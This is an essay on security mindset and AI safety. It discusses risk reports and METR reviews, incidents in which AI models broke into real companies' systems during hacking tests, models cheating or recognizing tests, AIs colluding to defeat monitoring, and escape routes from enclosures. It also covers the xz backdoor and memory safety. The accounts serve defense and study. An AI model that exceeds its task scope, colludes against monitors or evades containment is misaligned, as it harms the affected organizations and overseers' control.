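Some critics accept in principle that an AI could become hostile but want to see a feared failure happen before they give it much weight. Security researchers have a similar, blunt rule that people should bring a proof of concept (a working attack) or get out. The LessWrong writer lc recommended it for AI safety in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so anyone who lists every possible disaster will eventually look wise. Beginners also easily invent attacks that sound convincing but fail on some detail, often because a defender anticipated them.

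The example in lc's essay is fingerd, a program for looking up a computer's users, which a famous malicious program exploited in 1988. In the story, a partygoer tells the programmer that the language C makes it easy to write past the end of a block of memory. Without a demonstration, the two misunderstand the danger and agree on a defense against an attack that wouldn't work even without it.

In a second version, the programmer demands proof, and the partygoer spends eight weeks building a working attack on a sample program. The program sets aside 64 bytes for a password but never checks its length. A longer password overwrites the address where the program will continue, so the attacker can make the program run instructions hidden in the password. The programmer responds by blocking the program from running instructions stored in that part of memory.

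This blocks a real attack, but lc adds that the internet still goes down because an attacker later finds a way to reuse instructions already in the program. The deeper solution would have been to change the language or compiler so that a program could not corrupt its memory. The demonstration made both people better at ordinary paranoia but did not lead either of them to deep security.

Demanding a demonstration is reasonable when someone claims that a particular disaster will happen, or wants money or credit for finding a flaw. It is less reasonable when someone doubts a claim of safety. If a developer says that a model is almost certainly harmless, the developer should provide the evidence, and a critic can reasonably doubt the claim without identifying a specific flaw. Waiting for a demonstration can also leave too little time to prepare a defense. Cryptographers held a conference on defenses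 against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration had factored 15 into 3 and 5. No one could decrypt a secret message with such a machine, but cryptographers knew from the mathematics that a larger one could, and the replacement algorithms did not become standards until 2024.

A commenter on lc's essay wrote that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested a milder rule that people with arguments but no demonstration should admit they are unsure. That seems about right for the largest claims about AI, though smaller claims now have demonstrations.

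Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The incident shows that AI agents can exceed their instructions outside thought experiments. But it is only weak evidence that an AI would try to take control from its developers, because the model had been given a hacking task.

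### Safety that depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to the written safety story that Coral asked for. It argues in numbered claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through bad goals. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unnoticed. The third is that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive flaw in their goals that Anthropic doesn't know about. Outsiders can attack claims like these one at a time. The seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and Coral would send it back for the same reason as Amber's "sufficient entropy". Anthropic lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

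METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its training in good behavior. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

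The review was fairly light, and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. In terms of the AIXI example, METR was more confident that p was small than that the models would behave well if p were large. It did not find that the models had bad goals, so Pope may still be right about them. But METR's confidence rested on the assumption Coral would most like to remove.

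This assumption is reasonable if it is true and someone keeps checking it. Developers can test whether a model can carry out a long attack unaided, which is easier than determining its goals, but the result may not hold for a model released a few months later. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's earlier models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it also judged the risk low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities.

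A year later, in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The post also says that models had outgrown Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability. Because every new model passes these tests, the results can't show how close the next one is to being dangerous.

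If developers can no longer rely on models being weak, they will need evidence about what the models try to do. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, as Pope would have expected. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned in September that there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might undermine human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the companies' tests. Google's small run shows how a measure can improve while the behavior gets worse. The lower cheating rates would be more convincing if researchers had found them by examining finished work with methods that played no part in training.

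### Defending against an AI that is already hostile

Suppose the first task fails and an AI more capable than its developers is working against them. A list of foreseen attacks protects them only if the AI can't think of any others. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a builder who thinks of almost everything. The builder's machine performs a dangerous action when it receives a 20-character password. It sits in a fortress behind a door with twelve keys, and its only connection to the outside is a network cable. The builder has proved that the machine replies only "Yep" or "Nope" and never acts without the password.

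An attacker can ignore the fortress and measure how long each "Nope" takes. The program compares the passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes very slightly longer. With 95 possible characters, there are 95^20, or about 4 × 10^39, possible passwords. But an attacker who can settle one character at a time has only

20 × 95 = 1,900

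candidates to try. Network delays blur the differences, so the attacker may have to time each candidate a million times, for a total of 1.9 billion tries. At a thousand tries a second, this takes about 22 days.

The builder had relied on the replies revealing nothing but their words. A thicker wall or a thirteenth key would have made no difference. The direct fix is to make every reply take the same time. Limiting the number of guesses would also have helped, even if the builder had never heard of timing attacks.

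Designers can apply that second kind of protection to AI by limiting what it can do, however clever it is. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a machine that only answers whether a mathematical statement has a proof. It can send at most 20 bits, at fixed times, and something outside the machine partly guarantees the answer. Twenty bits allow about a million messages, while a page of 2,000 characters allows more than 10^3,900. Designers don't have to anticipate the persuasive speeches a hostile AI might write, because 20 bits is too short for one. Yudkowsky still wouldn't be certain that such a machine was safe, and most people want an AI that can do more.

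Less drastic limits, such as running an AI's proofs through a small checker, follow the same reasoning. If the payment company's AI has no access to the keys for the $196 million, no argument or trick inside its software can make it use them. The AI could still deceive the people who hold the keys. Yudkowsky expects that an AI far more intelligent than us could manipulate almost anyone who reads what it writes, and human judgment has no security guarantee. His prediction is about a machine nobody has built, but designers whose approval process assumes that staff can't be fooled should at least write that assumption down.

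The popular plan of having one AI watch another could fail in two ways. Two copies of one model may share the same blind spots, a common-cause failure, and they might also cooperate with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Researchers have shown that programs able to read each other's code can reliably cooperate even in a single round. Yudkowsky argues that people who propose setting AIs against each other rarely ask how the AIs might cooperate to defeat the plan, and tend to imagine them giving up.

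### Assumptions that nobody noticed

Designers can remove only the assumptions they notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The tests were safe only if the simulation was sealed, and for months nobody found out that it wasn't.

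The first search for such incidents had a similar weakness, because it covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access. That search found three break-ins. Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts that also had access, and found the fourth break-in only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then ran a wider search that didn't require knowing in advance which tests were online. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

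Anthropic could also have relied less on the original assumption, for example by running the tests behind a separate barrier that blocks all outside traffic unless someone opens it. The barrier would have stopped the test from reaching anything real, even with a mistake in the partner's configuration. But somebody has to think of adding the barrier, and its design also depends on assumptions about how the machines connect.

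Forgotten conditions are harder to find in the physical world than in mathematics, where a proof checker usually exposes them inside the verification boundary. No such check exists for a building full of computers and people. Researchers have shown that software can make a computer's memory chips give off signals on mobile phone frequencies, so an engineer who disconnects a machine from every network can't assume that it is unable to transmit. A metal enclosure blocks those signals, but nobody can list every other way a machine might affect its surroundings, and an AI that understands physics better than its designers might find one they have never heard of.

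Yudkowsky therefore doubts that people could ever knowingly secure a system against a superintelligent opponent. He would still consider building the enclosure in case the AI turns out to be hostile, but he wants the main defense to be an AI that doesn't want to get out.

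## Building the skill into an organization

Whether a company notices that its sealed simulation isn't sealed depends partly on who works there and whether anyone listens to them. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the dialogue about the merchant drones, is mainly about this problem. Amber hopes that Coral can give the company's leader, Mr. Topaz, a few tips. Coral thinks tips would be useless, because Mr. Topaz lacks even ordinary paranoia and nobody around him is in a position to make up for it.

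### Coral's reasons for giving up

Amber suggests appointing an adviser. Coral compares this to building a house while touching the bricks only with tweezers. An adviser has to win an argument every time the company wants to do something convenient, such as leaving every service on by default, and soon uses up the company's goodwill. For a project as hard as a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

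The company would also struggle to choose these people. Coral borrows the startup investor Paul Graham's argument that people with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but most heads of big companies don't have it, so they hire somebody who is good at acting the part. Investors may likewise be impressed by an executive who talks gravely about cybersecurity and shows them a slide of forbidden passwords. Coral's evidence is all the well-funded websites that demand a symbol in every password. Apparently none of them had anyone who knew better and had the standing to tell the chief executive. But a company with little to lose may not have cared much about its login page, so these sites are weaker evidence about companies whose survival depends on security.

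Mr. Topaz's staff plan to think about security once they have a working prototype. Amber imagines they would then spend a couple of days putting passwords on everything that faces the internet. Coral objects that every part an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does every part that those parts interact with. She expects a secure version of a new kind of product to take at least 50 percent or two years longer to build, whichever is less. A careful team can't count on better methods to make up the time, because a careless rival can use the same methods.

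Coral doubts that a company can start working on security late, and PayPal is a partial counterexample. It did not expect fraud to be a major problem when it started, and it succeeded largely because it became good at stopping fraud. However, its losses came as a stream of separate payments that staff could study, and one of its founders, Max Levchin, had a background in cryptography, which fits Coral's view of who needs to be in charge.

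### What a fivefold improvement is worth

Amber argues that raising the drone company's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral replies that advice doesn't add percentage points. It multiplies the odds, and the drone company's odds are terrible. Suppose they are 1,000,000 to 1 against, and some very tactful advice makes them five times better, or 200,000 to 1. The chance of success rises from

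1 / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.0001 percent to 1 / 200,001 ≈ 0.0005 percent.

A project that starts with a 15 percent chance has odds of 15 to 85. The same fivefold improvement makes them 75 to 85, and

75 / (75 + 85) ≈ 47 percent.

| Chance before | Chance after odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
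| 90% | 98% | 8 |

These chances follow the S-shaped logistic curve in the dialogue's title. The company would need more than seven fivefold improvements in a row to get from odds of a million to one against to Amber's 10 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but Coral invented the starting odds and has never met Mr. Topaz. Suppose Coral is 99 percent sure of the million-to-one estimate and would give the company a 10 percent chance if that estimate is wrong. The overall chance is then about 0.1 percent, a thousand times higher than Coral's figure. Some measures, such as limiting the cash each drone carries, help even a company that can't write secure software. Coral's reasoning is most useful for someone choosing between projects, since the same advice usually does more good at a company that already has most of what it needs.

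### Whether people can learn it

Coral describes security mindset as a rare talent, separate from intelligence or programming ability, but the dialogue gives no data for this. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* provides contrary evidence, since it found developers on two question-and-answer sites already questioning assumptions and thinking like attackers. But people who choose to discuss phishing there are probably more security-minded than most developers.

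The interviews by Schoenmakers and colleagues suggested that noticing anomalies, investigating them and judging their importance develop in different ways, which counts against the mindset being a single inborn gift. This evidence is weak because everyone interviewed already identified with the mindset, and the researchers did not compare them with people who had tried to learn it and failed. Some of the professionals also described downsides, including strain on their mental health, tension at work and damaged personal relationships. An employer that wants such people therefore has to put up with some friction, as Coral would expect.

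*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* summarizes two earlier studies. One compared 12 measures of ability, personality and motivation with superiors' ratings of 139 people in cybersecurity jobs. Interest in learning had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at 0.32, which accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in them. Technical knowledge had no significant correlation. But if Coral is right that managers can't recognize the skill, their ratings are a poor measure of it. The other study found that military cybersecurity staff were more suspicious than other personnel, and that those who had served longer were more suspicious still. The work may make people more suspicious, or trusting people may be more likely to leave.

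#### An exam that students had to cheat on

*Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, by Conti and Caroland, describes the best-known attempt to teach the attacker's half of the skill. In their US government course on cyber warfare, they told their 20 students, with little warning, to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. After the students protested, the instructors said they expected everyone to cheat and would fail anyone they caught.

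The instructors caught nobody. One student wrote the digits in Mandarin Chinese. Another printed them on the back of a desk nameplate and kept a second copy on a soda can. The winner made a false cover for a textbook, matching the font and color, and hid the digits in its text. One student learned only the first ten digits and made up the rest, correctly guessing that the instructors wouldn't check them all.

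Schneier wrote in 2008 about how hard the security mindset is to teach, and four years later he shared Conti and Caroland's exercise with his readers in *Teaching the Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2012). The exercise clearly got students to look for weaknesses, but Conti and Caroland admit that they didn't try very hard to catch anyone. They also did not measure the students' skill before or after, so their claim that such exercises have a lasting effect is an impression.

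The exam also trained only ordinary paranoia. The students could have practiced deep security by redesigning it. Banning soda cans and nameplates would block two of the tricks they had used, but printing the digits on the exam paper and asking a question about them would make every hidden copy useless, including copies hidden in ways nobody had thought of.

#### What the courses measured

Other courses rarely offer better evidence. *An Evidence-Based Curriculum Initiative for Hardware Reverse Engineering Education* (2024) reviewed courses on taking hardware apart to learn how it works, and found no agreement on how thoroughly to evaluate them. Several relied on students' own reports of what they knew, and the most careful added a quiz. Reviews of cybersecurity education in general had found the same.

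Švábenský and Cermak (2018), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, had students learn attack and defense by building games for each other. The players rated the games very highly, which shows they liked them. Students in *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025) reported that they had become better at finding vulnerabilities and could give concrete examples of threats they had previously known only vaguely. *Practicing your security mindset*, an assignment at Carleton College, gives students credit for posting two observations a term in the style of Schneier's ants. The assignment takes little effort and probably encourages the habit, but students get credit for posting regardless of what they noticed.

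Self-reports are a particularly bad measure of this skill because people without it may not know what they are missing. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), students decided whether to trust AI agent add-ons that combine instructions, settings and helper programs. Before the lesson, they rated themselves highest on making that decision, but their confidence did not mean they were prepared. Afterward, six of them were more specific about what to check.

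*Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) uses a better kind of measure. Researchers scored student teams' threat models from 0 to 3 on each of several points to compare classes that had and hadn't studied how the parts of a system affect each other. A test of deep security would go further and score designs by the doubtful assumptions students removed. Until someone runs such a test, there is little reason to believe either that the deeper skill is innate or that one course can teach it.

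### Training someone to judge experts

A company may not need to make its managers into experts if one trusted person can learn to recognize experts. A reader's comment under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a big medical-equipment company that made one of its own development managers the head of security. He hired consultants for the company's projects, took courses and went to hacker conferences such as Def Con. After some years he knew the culture well enough to judge consultants' work and hire real professionals, and he had made friends who could help.

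The commenter thinks this is the best route for a company that starts with no expertise. The manager was already loyal to the company, so he probably had more influence than an outside adviser. The company accepted that it would waste some money on bad consultants while he learned. The commenter warns that the method would stop working if every company tried it at once, because the beginners would mostly meet other beginners.

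The same commenter reports that the security staff at a second big company grew tired of having too little influence and quit after some years. These are one person's anecdotes, and neither includes any measure of how secure the products became. Still, the first suggests that Coral is too pessimistic about whether outsiders can learn to recognize the skill, and the second supports Coral's point about authority.

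Another reader proposed developing an accurate test of security mindset and making a high score prestigious, so that managers could hire people whose skill they couldn't judge themselves. Someone objected that programming contests don't seem to be the best way to choose programmers. A company can run a more modest test by planting flaws in a copy of its software and seeing which consultants find them, although this would mostly reward ordinary paranoia.

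### Tools that make the mistake impossible

The strongest alternative to Coral's view is that most developers don't need the skill, because a few specialists can build tools that make dangerous mistakes difficult. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reviews experiments that give some reason to prefer this to training. Programmers who understood the relevant ideas did not always store passwords securely, and years of experience with Java had no significant effect. Copying and pasting code helped, presumably because some of the copied code was better than what people wrote themselves. In another experiment, developers who relied on the forum Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation, so the benefit of copying depends on who wrote the original.

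In John_Maxwell's example, an engineer used the wrong print function on a web page. Training would remind engineers to choose the sanitized function. A specialist could instead change the standard function so that it accepts only sanitized text. An engineer who forgets to sanitize the text then gets an error message, and the page doesn't go live until someone fixes the error. Google calls this general approach Safe Coding.

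#### Android's figures

Google's largest published example is memory safety in Android, its phone operating system. Programs written in C and C++ can write past the end of a block of memory, as in lc's story. Rust, a newer language, can do the same low-level jobs, but its compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and a running Rust program normally stops before it writes out of bounds.

Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported that about 21 percent of new low-level code was in Rust, and that nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust. Google did not expect the count to stay at zero. According to The Hacker News (2025), Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%* reports that their share of all Android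 vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that this share then dropped below 20 percent for the first time.

By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one case is imprecise, but if the true rate were 1 per million lines, still a thousandth of the C and C++ rate, there would be only about a 4 percent chance of finding one or fewer in 5 million lines. The comparison probably favors Rust somewhat, because people have had less time to search the newer code.

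Better programmers are unlikely to explain such a large difference, since many of Android's developers write both Rust and C++. Google also concentrated on new and actively changing code instead of rewriting the whole system, which is encouraging for companies that didn't start with security in mind. Amber had asked Coral not to tell Mr. Topaz to start over in another language.

Google's figures also bear on Coral's claim that secure software takes longer. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Coral could reply that a careless rival can also use Rust and skip everything else, but the rival would still have to mark code "unsafe" to bypass Rust's main protections, so carelessness no longer saves time with this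 mistake. Rust may not be responsible for the whole difference, because Google did not assign projects to languages at random and teams may have chosen Rust for tidier jobs.

#### What the tools leave open

About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, because an operating system sometimes has to handle memory directly. That is roughly 200,000 of 5 million lines that need special attention, and reviewers can find them with a text search. The vulnerability that Google caught before release was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a program for reading images. A second protection would have stopped attackers from using it, because Android's memory allocator surrounds certain allocations with guard pages, and a program that writes into a guard page crashes.

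*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar flaw that the Anthropic model found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers who share a computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but one of its unsafe operations let a hostile customer write into the host computer's memory. An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the host, though the model did not manage to take control of it.

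Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that the most severe of the patched flaws let an attacker run code remotely without the user doing anything. A cash machine written in Rust would still have paid the thief who put another customer's account number on his own card, and Rust can't check whether a merchant drone is paying too much. Safe Coding works best for mistakes that specialists have seen many times, while Coral is most worried about new kinds of products, for which nobody has yet built the tools.

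Automatic checks are becoming more useful as AI writes more code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied professional engineers who had started working before, during or after the spread of AI coding assistants. Engineers who use an assistant tend to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. By then they are short of time and apply their knowledge less consistently. A compiler applies its rules to every line, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

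Coral would still be right that somebody needs the authority to choose the tools and make everyone use them. But the specialist has to win the argument only once, instead of every time a programmer wants to do something convenient.

### OpenBSD's thirty years of practice

OpenBSD is a free operating system that a fairly small group has developed since 1995, with security as a main goal. Coral uses it as a model here and in the dialogue that MIRI published, which mentions the developers' practice of treating crashes as security holes. OpenBSD's own account of its reviews is similar. Its programmers fix bugs without first proving that an attacker could exploit them, and have sometimes learned months later that one could.

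The developers also limit what the system does. Coral says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because its reviewers couldn't check that much code or keep track of that many assumptions. Most network services are off until a user turns them on. The project boasts that its default installation has had only two remotely exploitable holes in its history. This is a good record, but it doesn't cover services that users turn on or attacks by people who already have an account.

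In 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The faulty code dated from 1998, so reviewers had missed the flaw for 27 years. The code is part of selective acknowledgment, a feature that lets a receiver report which later pieces arrived when some data goes missing. The sender keeps a list of the remaining gaps.

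The flaw combined several small mistakes:

1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but didn't check the start. By itself this was normally harmless.
2. If one report filled the only hole in the list and also created a new one, OpenBSD deleted the only entry and then tried to attach the new hole to it. The machine crashed.
3. This should have been impossible, because the start of the range would have to come both before the hole and after the last data received.
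4. The numbers that label the data wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion, and OpenBSD's way of comparing them works only if they are less than half that distance apart. Since nobody checked the start, an attacker could choose one that was too far away.

A smaller circle of 16 numbers shows how the impossible case happens. Suppose a number counts as later than another if it is fewer than eight steps ahead, and earlier if it is eight or more. The hole starts at 1, and the last data received is 4. An attacker sends a range that starts at 10. Because 10 is nine steps ahead of 1 but only six ahead of 4, it counts as both earlier than 1 and later than 4.

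This is the kind of harmless anomaly that Felten warned about. The comparison relied on an assumption about honest machines, and nothing forced a dishonest machine to satisfy it. Checking the start of the range would have removed the assumption, even if the reviewer had never noticed the possible crash. Reviewers who treat every crash as serious can miss this kind of flaw because nothing crashes until someone combines the pieces.

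Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and it turned up several dozen other findings. This flaw, the most critical of them all, could have let someone repeatedly take down a company's servers, but not break into them. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, the same model found a flaw and wrote an attack that gave a stranger complete control of a machine through its file-sharing service. The two searches were not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that OpenBSD's discipline reduced the damage even though its developers did not find every flaw.

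### How an outsider can tell practice from show

An outsider who can't judge a company's engineering can still look for signs of good security that are hard to fake. Certificates, training days and a head of security are easy to display. Giving up a feature is harder, so the outsider can ask what the company has refused to build or has delayed for security reasons, and who made the decision. If nobody can remember an example, the security staff may have little influence.

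Developers and their managers may see security design differently. In *Investigate how developers and managers view security design in software* (2023), managers focused on improving developers' skills, while developers put more weight on a cohesive and supportive workplace. Respondents wanted security experts inside development teams. An outsider could ask developers whether they know such an expert and when they last changed something on that person's advice.

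Figures are more convincing if they cover several years and include a denominator. "We fixed 500 vulnerabilities" could describe a careful company or a careless one. Android's rate of vulnerabilities per million lines of code is more informative, and it would be hard to achieve by fixing flaws one at a time. Google also published its near miss in CrabbyAVIF, including a gap in its crash reports that had slowed its response. No public release had contained the flaw, so a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to disclose it.

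How a company treats awkward reports is another sign, and outsiders can sometimes check it. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026) describes sending 95 reports to Google's reward program for Android and Google devices and receiving $250 in total. He compared the reports Google had closed with the software on its current phones. In eight cases, Google had rejected the report as a duplicate or not a vulnerability, but the shipped code now had a check where he had said one was missing. This is one side of a dispute, and earlier reports from other people could explain some of the fixes. The method is still good, because it compares what a company tells people with what it ships. The case also shows that a company with excellent tools may handle strangers' reports badly.

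Some claims have to stay secret for a while. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, more than 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Instead, they published hashes of some of the documents about the flaws and promised to release the documents once the disclosure process was over. Anyone can then hash a released document and compare the result with the published hash. A match shows that the document hasn't changed since the hash was published, though someone still has to test whether the flaw is real.

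## Keeping the discipline in decentralized defense projects

Coral wants a security expert with enough authority to refuse a feature. Much of the software that banks, hospitals and governments depend on has no such person. Volunteers maintain it, anyone may copy or change it, and no one can order its users to install an update. Some people want more of the world's protection to come from software like this. The projects that make it need a way to remove doubtful assumptions without a boss who insists on it.

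### What d/acc proposes

Buterin returned in *d/acc* (2025) to an idea he first set out in 2023, decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's 2023 essay brought together ideas that people often think are in tension.

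Buterin lists four areas of defense: physical, biological, cyber and information. Solar panels and batteries help a town keep running when the grid fails. Air filters slow the spread of disease, and mathematical proof and sandboxes protect computers. For information, he likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds a note to a post when people who usually disagree rate the note helpful.

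He wants these tools to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". One reason is that a central authority can be the source of the danger. He complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If everyone's precautions depend on one agency, its mistake weakens them all at once, which is a common-cause failure.

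Removing the assumption that rulers will be good applies deep security to politics, but like hashing, it adds other assumptions. Somebody has to find defenses that take fewer resources than the attacks they stop, and enough people have to use them. The tools also have to be sound, although d/acc puts nobody in charge of ensuring that.

### Whether there is enough time

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that the world could build all these defenses if very powerful AI were fifty years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up good technology won't be enough, and governments will also have to slow down dangerous technology.

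Buterin answered with two policies he would support if time were short. The first was legal liability for people who use, offer or develop AI that does damage. He also suggested holding owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or factory would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, whoever wrote the software.

If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each signature would cover every chip, so no body could shut down one country's machines and leave another's running. The chips would stop if any signature were missing. This is a fail-safe default, but it would also let any one body stop them all for a bad reason. A flaw in the chips'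 signature check would defeat all three bodies' control at once. Buterin calls both policies temporary because he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what only a supercomputer can do now.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and humanity faces either near-utopia or annihilation by 2030. Buterin replied that July, and Kokotajlo reposted the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin's main complaint was that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. The AI kills most people with engineered diseases, but Buterin thought the world should by then have far better medicine, air filtering and disease detection. He also thought that people who ignore these defenses are too ready to back one well-meaning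 country or company in a race for control.

This is a good reply if the hostile AI has to break through defenses that others run. It is weaker in the scenario's bad ending, because people have already let the AI run much of the government, the army and industry. An air filter will keep working even if the AI is hostile, but a disease-detection network that gets its software updates from the AI may not.

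The reply also depends on defenders having AI that is nearly as good as the attacker's. Buterin had described how this could fail on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If every AI improves exponentially, a leader that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. Suppose each AI's ability x grows at a rate of x², so that

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

Two AIs that start at capability levels of 1.1 and 1.0 reach 9.2 and 5 at time 0.8, and 110 and 10 at time 0.9, when the leader is eleven times as capable as its rival. Nobody knows whether AI will improve like this, but if it does, d/acc has much less to offer.

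Buterin has kept the same aims. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", which protects people without taking away their freedom. None of this explains how a project without a boss keeps its own software secure, so we have to look at projects that have tried.

### The stranger who helped with xz

xz is a free program for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it in his spare time. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The next year, other accounts that may have belonged to the same operation complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. He answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually gained the power to publish new versions, and in February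 and March 2024 published two that contained a backdoor.

The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to servers remotely. Whoever held a certain secret key could have run commands on an affected server without a password. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the backdoor on March 29, before it had reached the stable versions of the major Linux distributions. He had noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should, and had traced the delay to xz.

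Public code helped here because Freund could take apart a program he had no part in writing. Before that, it had helped less than people might expect. Jia Tan had hidden most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the package that distributors downloaded but not in the public repository, where reviewers would read the code. Anyone could have compared the two, but apparently nobody had done so closely enough to find the script.

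No project had also taken responsibility for the link between sshd and xz. sshd doesn't use xz itself, but several Linux distributions had added a feature that told the startup manager, systemd, when sshd was ready, and the systemd library they used for this also loaded xz. Server logins therefore depended on the security of xz, a responsibility Collin had never agreed to take on.

One response is to check maintainers' identities, which would help against the next Jia Tan but not against an honest maintainer whose computer has been hacked. The developers of sshd took a better approach in July 2024, when they released a version that sends the status message itself, in a few lines of code, without the systemd library. A login program built this way no longer depends on anyone at xz being honest. But other programs still load xz, and somebody needs to ask whether each of them has to.

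### PHP's two-year delay

About 70 percent of websites whose server language is known use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. In the more serious one, if a request hit its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data in memory and later treat it as valid. The other let a request use memory that belonged to an earlier request, after a badly timed error.

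PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the delay in fixing a memory problem. In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years, and a developer fixing one of its findings saw the first signs of the problem. The security team drafted several solutions, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, creating new ways to crash a server, or requiring code changes in many extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

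PHP's team left the flaw unfixed because nobody had yet found a way to attack it, and other problems with obvious consequences seemed more urgent. Coral's ordinary paranoid treats anomalies the same way. OpenBSD's developers would have fixed the flaw without waiting for an attack, but they have fewer users to upset and are more willing to drop features. PHP's team had a harder choice, and nobody had the authority to make it. The team has since begun to decide by majority.

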